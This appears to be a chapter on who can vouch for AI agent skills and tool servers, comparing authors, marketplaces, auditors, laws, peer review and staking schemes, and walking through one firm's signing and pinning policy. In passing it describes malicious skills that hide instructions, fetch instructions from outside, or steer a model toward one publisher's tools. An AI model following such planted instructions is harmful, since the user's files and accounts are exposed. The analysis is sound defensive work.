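Public key infrastructure (PKI) is the system of authorities and certificates that identifies websites and software publishers. A certificate authority can confirm that a key belongs to a particular person. In *Ten Risks of PKI*, Ellison and Schneier (2000) asked whom people trust when they rely on such an authority, and for what. They wrote that in the cryptographic literature, a "trusted" authority is only one that handles its own private keys well. That doesn't make its certificates enough to justify accepting a micropayment or a million-dollar purchase order. They also asked who had given the authorities their position, and noted that every practice statement they had read disclaimed all liability.

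The same questions apply to any voucher, meaning a party whose word Tom relies on when deciding whether to install a component. Mira can vouch for what she meant city-weather to do, and a marketplace can vouch that her account uploaded it. Neither knows what is on Tom's computer or how much harm a mistake would do there.

### The candidates

| Voucher | What it can know | What it loses if wrong | Who can drop it | Conflict of interest | How far it scales |
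|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Her own intentions and most of the code | Her reputation, if she uses her real name | Each user | Wants people to install the component | To every component |
| Marketplace | Accounts, uploads and patterns across publishers | Some goodwill | Users and agent makers who choose another source | Grows by listing more | Very far, with automated checks |
| Maker of the agent or operating system | How the agent uses the component, and users' complaints | Customers | Users, by changing product | Sells competing features | Very far for scans, much less for human review |
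| Independent auditor | Whatever it had the time and access to examine | Future contracts | Anyone who accepts its reports | The publisher often pays it | To a few valuable components |
| Employer | Its own data, staff and risks | Its own data and money | Its managers | May prefer whatever is cheapest to run | To its own staff |
| Foundation | The projects it supports | Donations and reputation | Its members or board | Depends on donors | To those projects |
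| State | Incident reports and documents it can demand | Little directly | Voters and courts | Its own agencies may want to exploit flaws | To a whole market, slowly |
| Peers | Code they read for their own use | Little, unless they stake money | Each user who relies on them | May favour friends | To popular components |

The employer has the most to lose but usually knows the least about the code. Most of the parties that know the code best have little at stake. An employer can learn more about the code by paying an auditor to review it.

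Microsoft 365 Certification involves an audit and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) of an app's data handling, security and account management. Customers can look up which Copilot agents have passed. The certification covers the publisher's systems as well as the software, which suits remote tool servers because users can't inspect the programs those servers run.

Foundations have mostly paid for shared infrastructure instead of judging individual packages. The Rust Foundation's *Strengthening Rust Security with Alpha-Omega* describes a $216,000 contribution from Alpha-Omega, a project funded by large technology companies. The money supports trusted publishing on crates.io and a Rust version of Capslock, a tool that reports what a package's code can do. These improvements help every publisher on the registry, including malicious ones.

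### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft require

Anthropic's directory lists connectors, its name for remote tool servers, and plugins, which can bundle skills and local tool servers. Anyone on a paid Claude plan can submit one. Anthropic scans each submission automatically and by default lists it with a Community label. It may then move listings that seem highly useful to a slower review, which leads to a Verified label. Anthropic's *Connector review criteria* says that staff run a functional test of each tool in that review. Anthropic describes the Verified label as a quality signal, though a user could easily take it to mean that Anthropic found the tool safe. Tools run the same way under either label.

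The rules are stricter than the labels suggest. Anthropic bans hidden or encoded instructions, as well as skills and tool servers that direct Claude to fetch instructions from outside sources. AIR's test skill would have broken the second rule, although an automatic scan might not have detected the violation because the linked page was harmless at first. Tools that a publisher marks as read-only can run without confirmation for each call, so a dishonest publisher has a reason to mislabel a tool that changes or sends something.

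OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* cover one directory for ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. Every submission must come from an individual or organisation whose identity OpenAI has verified, and OpenAI scans skills automatically. The guidelines forbid descriptions that steer the model towards one publisher's tools, a technique Anbiaee and colleagues used in their experiment. They also forbid a single general-purpose tool that could run operations the reviewers never saw.

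Microsoft has separate rules for its marketplace and for Windows. The marketplace requires an agent's calls to a tool server to go to the developer's verified domain or a subdomain, without redirecting elsewhere (Microsoft (2024)). This would prevent a listing from being quietly switched to a stranger's server, provided the developer still controls the domain.

Microsoft's *Securing the Model Context Protocol* (2025) announced that tool servers on Windows would need a code signature, partly so that Microsoft could revoke them, and that servers could not change their tool definitions while running. By November, *Preparing for what's next* (2025) described a policy under which Windows, by default, offers agents only packaged, signed servers that declare the capabilities they need. Developers can relax the checks for testing. Windows runs these servers in a separate session under a separate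 user account, so they can't read the user's files without permission.

This containment has a gap in the preview version, where Microsoft grants file access to the app that uses the servers rather than to each server. If Tom lets one server read his documents, every other server that app uses can read them too, including any he would not have approved.

| Directory | Who can publish | Main checks | Examples of what it refuses |
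|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anyone on a paid plan, with verified contact details | Automatic scan; functional tests for some listings | Tools that move money; instructions fetched from elsewhere |
| OpenAI | Verified individuals and organisations | Review, with automatic scans of skills | Unofficial connectors to other companies' services |
| Microsoft's marketplace | Publishers who complete an attestation about their app | Validation against its policies, and Responsible AI checks | Simple utilities; tool servers outside the developer's domain |
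| Windows registry | Developers who package and sign the server | Signature, declared capabilities, containment | Unpackaged servers, unless the user lowers the protections |

Neither Anthropic's directory policy nor OpenAI's guidelines require a signature that users could check themselves. Tom therefore relies on the company's servers to deliver the version the company examined.

### Central gatekeepers or open choice?

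People who favour a gatekeeper can point to Whitten and Tygar's study and to Docker Content Trust as evidence that most users can't or won't check keys and publishers. A company that runs a directory can do that work once for everyone. It sees all the uploads, so it can spot twelve accounts publishing more than a thousand malicious packages. It can also remove a component from everyone's search results within hours, as Vercel and GitHub did with the fake Paperclip skills. Anthropic says listing is free, needs no negotiated agreement, and follows one review process for everyone, which partly addresses the worry about favouritism.

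The case for open choice starts with the power to delist. Anthropic may remove software "at any time for any reason" without liability to the publisher, and may change its terms without notice. It has no duty to monitor what it lists, and publishers must cover claims against it that arise from their software. Ellison and Schneier complained of authorities that asked for trust and disclaimed responsibility, and the same complaint applies to these terms. Ordinary commercial caution also explains the terms, since a company that accepted liability for third-party software would probably list very little of it.

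Small publishers also find the rules harder to meet. Suppose Mira, who works alone, wants to list city-weather:

- OpenAI says that plugins should do things its products can't already do. If ChatGPT can answer questions about umbrellas, her plugin may have no place there.
- OpenAI doesn't approve plugins that mainly serve as unofficial connectors to somebody else's service. Anthropic requires connectors to call the publisher's own service or one the publisher legitimately passes requests to. Mira uses a public weather service, so she may have to show that she has permission.
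- Microsoft's marketplace says simple utilities are "not a good fit".
- All three want privacy policies or other paperwork that a company has anyway and a volunteer has to write.

Some of these rules have a security purpose, such as the ban on unofficial middlemen, which keeps out tools that could copy everything passing through them. The rule against duplicating built-in features is harder to justify on security grounds, because it protects the company from competition whether or not the plugin is safe.

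How much a refusal harms Mira depends on whether users can bypass the directory. Claude accepts custom connectors that aren't listed, and Windows has a setting for less protected servers, so a delisted publisher can still reach determined users. But most people will probably use whatever appears in the directory's search results. The case for gatekeepers is also weaker without malware measurements from the reviewed directories. The known campaigns hit open marketplaces, but researchers have scanned those far more, and none of the published counts covers Anthropic's or OpenAI's directory.

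### What the law requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, applies to hardware and software supplied commercially on the EU market. The maker must assess the product's security risks, supply it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, list its software components, and fix security holes for a support period of normally at least five years.

Since 11 September 2026, the regulation has required makers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in their product, and to send a fuller notice within 72 hours. The remaining duties apply from 11 December 2027. Breaking the main requirements can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

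From then on, products will need the CE mark, but the makers of most products will assess them and apply the mark without an outside inspector. The mark on a typical tool server would therefore be the author's own claim that it complies, with a legal penalty if the claim is wrong. National authorities can investigate afterwards and order a product off the market.

Much of what agents install may fall outside the Act. It doesn't cover a volunteer who publishes a free skill with no commercial purpose. Its definition of software refers to computer code, so it may not cover a skill that consists only of written instructions. It probably doesn't cover a purely remote tool server either, unless the server is the online part of a product the same maker supplies. Foundations that support open-source software for commercial use have lighter duties, such as keeping a security policy and cooperating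 with the authorities.

The Act could have more effect through the companies that use these components. A maker that builds a third-party component into its own product must do due diligence on it, even if the component is free. If an agent's maker bundled city-weather, the maker would have to do its own check of the skill. The Act also allows the European Commission to set up voluntary security attestations for open-source software, which other companies could use as evidence of that diligence.

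### Code reviews by peers

Programmers already rely on one another's judgement. In *Trusting code in the wild*, Hamer, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 285 Rust developers. Only 24 per cent often reviewed a package before adding or updating it, and many said reviewing every change was infeasible. More of them, 51 per cent, often considered the contributors' reputation.

The researchers also mapped collaborations among 6,949 contributors to popular Rust packages and tested whether a contributor's position in that network predicted how closely others reviewed their code. Position explained at most 13 per cent of the variation, but the researchers still recommend a reputation badge based on the network. The badge could help reviewers decide what to check first, but it would have steered them away from the code of the trusted contributor behind the xz backdoor.

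cargo-vet, a tool from Mozilla, lets projects share the reviews themselves. When a developer adds outside Rust code to the Firefox browser, the tool checks whether somebody has recorded an audit of it. Mozilla's *Securing our Rust supply chain with cargo-vet* says that the build system rejects changes that fail, although Mozilla may allow exceptions. Other projects can import Mozilla's audits, and Google publishes its own in the same form. *Cargo Sherlock*, a research tool that estimates how much trust a Rust package demands, uses these audits as one of its inputs (*Cargo Sherlock* (2025)).

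Each entry in Firefox's audit file names the reviewer, the package and the standard it met, such as "safe-to-deploy". Some entries cover a single version, while others accept everything that one named account publishes between two dates. One entry accepts whatever a particular account publishes for the package audio_thread_priority from May 2019 to February 2026. The reviewer and the publisher are the same person, a Mozilla developer who notes that he wrote most of the code. That is a reasonable shortcut for a colleague's work, but it isn't an independent review. Anyone who took over his publishing account could have released a malicious version that the entry accepted.

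cargo-vet has a modest following. Lib.rs' *cargo-vet* page, part of an index of Rust packages, showed 13,866 downloads a month in January 2026. Automated builds probably account for many of those, so the number of projects is likely much smaller.

crev, an older tool for the same job, keeps more of PGP's design. Each reviewer signs their reviews, and each user chooses which reviewers to trust, directly or through other reviewers. Crev's developers hold that scans and metrics can't replace human judgement, and that trust should be spread over many people so that one malicious reviewer can't abuse it.

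Vouching for packages through shared code reviews, as crev does, requires many reviewers. In the forum thread *What do you think about Crev Code REView?*, one of crev's co-authors wrote that too few people were submitting reviews, though no dishonest reviews had appeared yet. An undated announcement, *"Rust code reviews" web site for cargo-crev*, counted more than 900 reviews of more than 500 packages. crates.io had 92,231 packages when Hamer and colleagues collected their data in 2022 and 2023. The lack of dishonest reviews is weak evidence that crev is safe, because attackers had little to gain from such a small system.

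### Vouching for people

The developer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch in February 2026 to deal with a flood of poor AI-generated contributions to open-source projects. Each project keeps a text file of people who may contribute, and project members can add a name or "denounce" somebody to block them. According to *Vouch* (mitchellh, 2026), the system is experimental, and the terminal program Ghostty uses it. Hashimoto leaves the criteria for vouching to each project (quoted in Willison, 2026).

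A project can also import other projects' lists, so that somebody trusted in one is automatically accepted in another. PGP is stricter, because accepting somebody's key doesn't mean accepting the people they certify. If twenty projects import each other's lists, an attacker needs to convince only the least careful one. A denunciation could spread the same way, even if it was unfair.

rosslazer, in *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*, describes a program that collects these lists and scores each person, giving more weight to projects with many GitHub stars. Few projects had adopted Vouch at that point. As AIR's test showed, stars are a poor measure of how carefully a project checks what it accepts.

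Vouch controls who may propose changes, so it doesn't evaluate the finished skill. It can still protect a skill indirectly if it keeps an attacker from contributing to the project behind it.

### Vouching with money

AgentVouch's *The Skills Supply Chain Attack Nobody Is Talking About* describes a scheme in which a voucher stakes SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, on a skill and loses the stake if a dispute shows that the skill is malicious. The skill's author receives 60 per cent of each sale, and the vouchers share the other 40 per cent in proportion to their stakes. In February 2026 AgentVouch was an entry in a programming competition and ran on Solana's test network, where the coins have no value, so nobody has yet shown how it works with real money at risk.

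Whether the stake makes anyone read the skill depends on the odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Nadia stakes $1,000, that somebody eventually proves half of all malicious skills to be malicious, and that an hour's reading costs her $50. If she vouches without reading, she can expect to lose:

expected loss = P(malicious) × P(proved) × stake

If 12 per cent of skills are malicious, as on ClawHub in early February, a voucher's expected loss from approving one unread is 0.12 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $60, so reading it is worth the $50. At 0.3 per cent, the rate ClawScan found in May, the expected loss is $1.50, so she earns more by approving popular skills unread and collecting her share of the sales. A larger stake would restore the incentive to read, but it would exclude vouchers with little money, however careful they are.

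An attacker can also vouch for his own skill. If it steals a wallet holding $5,000 before anyone proves the case, he can afford to lose his $1,000 stake. AgentVouch's description also doesn't name a judge for disputes. Whoever fills that role would control everyone's stake, so users would ultimately have to trust that party.

These schemes repair different faults of PGP's web of trust:

| Fault of the old web of trust | cargo-vet | crev | Vouch | AgentVouch |
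|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vouches for a person's identity, not for code | Repaired for reviewed versions | Repaired | Vouches for people, on any ground a project chooses | Vouches for a skill |
| Old certifications stay in force | Blanket entries have an end date | Each review covers one version | No expiry date in the list | Age raises a skill's score |
| Anyone can add junk entries | Repaired; projects choose whose audits to import | Users ignore reviewers they don't trust | Repaired; only a project's members add names | Entries cost money |
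| Careless vouching costs nothing | Remains | Remains | Remains | Repaired on paper |
| Leaves out honest strangers | Remains | Remains | Remains | Strangers can pay to vouch |

cargo-vet comes closest to something a company could copy for skills. It works because Mozilla and Google have to review the code anyway, and sharing the result costs them little. Companies that scan or read skills for their own staff are in the same position.

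### Why two vouchers can be worth little more than one

If a marketplace and an agent's maker both approve city-weather after running the same version of the same scanner, Tom has one opinion to rely on, not two independent ones.

In a hypothetical example, a marketplace has 10,000 skills, of which 100 are malicious. A scanner catches 80 per cent of the malicious skills, and a human reader working independently of it catches 70 per cent. Each wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the harmless skills.

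| Who has approved the skill | Malicious skills left | Harmless skills left | Chance that an approved skill is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 9,900 | 1.00% |
| Marketplace, using the scanner | 20 | 9,405 | 0.21% |
| Marketplace and agent maker, both using the scanner | 20 | 9,405 | 0.21% |
| Marketplace, using the scanner, and the human reader | 6 | 8,935 | 0.07% |

The second scan removes none of the 20 that got through, while the reader removes 14, despite being worse at the job than the scanner.

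The gap widens if attackers test their skills against the scanner before uploading them. All 100 malicious skills then pass both scans, and the chance that an approved skill is malicious is 1.05 per cent, slightly higher than with no check, because the scanner has rejected only harmless skills. With the human reader, the chance is 0.33 per cent.

Real vouchers overlap in this way. ClawHub's ClawScan and NVIDIA's release process both use SkillSpector, so their approvals are only partly independent, although each adds other checks. Scoring systems can hide the overlap. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a score that combines a skill's origin, behaviour, community and history, and proves that extra positive evidence never lowers it. This is sensible, but a score that rose with each approval would count the same scan twice. If each attestation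 names its tools and versions, as Nadia's does, software can count approvals from the same scanner as one.

### One company's policy

Tom's employer, a small shipping firm, can combine several vouchers. Its administrator, Priya, writes a rule with three conditions for city-weather (the digest is invented):

| Condition | Value |
|---|---|
| Publisher identity | mira@example.com, with a login through Google |
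| Review | One unexpired attestation from Nadia for the same digest |
| Pinned digest | 4fd2… |

The conditions do their work at different times:

1. Priya downloads version 1.0. Her software confirms that the signature carries Mira's identity, using the check on the identity provider and account that keyless signing requires.
2. It confirms that Nadia signed an attestation for digest 4fd2…, valid until 1 March 2027, and that her scope and result meet the firm's rules.
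3. Priya adds 4fd2… to the firm's signed list, which goes to every staff computer.
4. Each time Tom's agent loads the skill, his computer computes the folder archive's digest again and refuses to load it if it differs from the list.
5. On 1 March the attestation expires. The software blocks the skill or warns Priya, whichever she has chosen, until Nadia or somebody else reviews it again.

Once Priya has pinned the digest, the daily check doesn't need the publisher's identity, because only one set of files can match. She needs the identity again when version 1.1 appears, to tell Mira's update from a stranger's. Identity is also more useful to people who know the publisher, and a pin to people who don't. Mozilla's blanket entries save work by accepting any version from a known colleague, while Priya accepts one version from somebody she has never met.

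For a remote tool server, she could apply the first two conditions to the operator and its published description, but a pinned digest would cover only the description, not the program the server runs. On Windows, administrators can partly make up for this by choosing which servers each agent may use and logging what passes between them.

Requiring every voucher to agree protects against a compromised voucher much better than accepting the approval of any one. Suppose, for illustration, that each voucher independently has a 2 per cent chance of being compromised in a given year. If the firm installed anything that one of three vouchers approved, the chance that an attacker controlled at least one would be 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9 per cent. If it required two particular vouchers to agree, the chance that an attacker controlled both would be 0.02², or 0.04 per cent. However, either voucher could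 then block a legitimate update by being slow or unavailable.

An attacker who took over one party would gain the following:

| Party the attacker controls | What he gains | What still protects Tom's firm |
|---|---|---|
| Mira's account | He can sign a malicious version 1.1 | Nadia hasn't reviewed it, and its digest isn't on the list |
| Nadia's signing key | He can approve any skill in her name | He also needs Mira's signature, and Priya has to accept the version |
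| Peer reviewers | He can approve malicious versions for every project that imports their reviews | The firm doesn't import them |
| Marketplace | He can swap files or hold back a security fix | The signature and digest expose a swap, but not a delay |
| Foundation that runs a signing service | He can issue a certificate in Mira's name | The review and the digest |
| State authority that receives incident reports | He can learn of unrepaired security holes in many products | Nothing in this policy |
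| Maker of Tom's agent | He can send an update that reads Tom's files directly | Nothing, unless the firm checks those updates separately |
| Priya's account | He can change all three conditions for every computer | Nothing in this policy |

Priya's account is the most valuable target inside the firm, because her list overrides everyone else's opinion. The firm could require a second administrator to sign each change, just as TUF requires several root keys. In a firm with only one administrator, an outside provider could hold the second key, but it could then also block changes.
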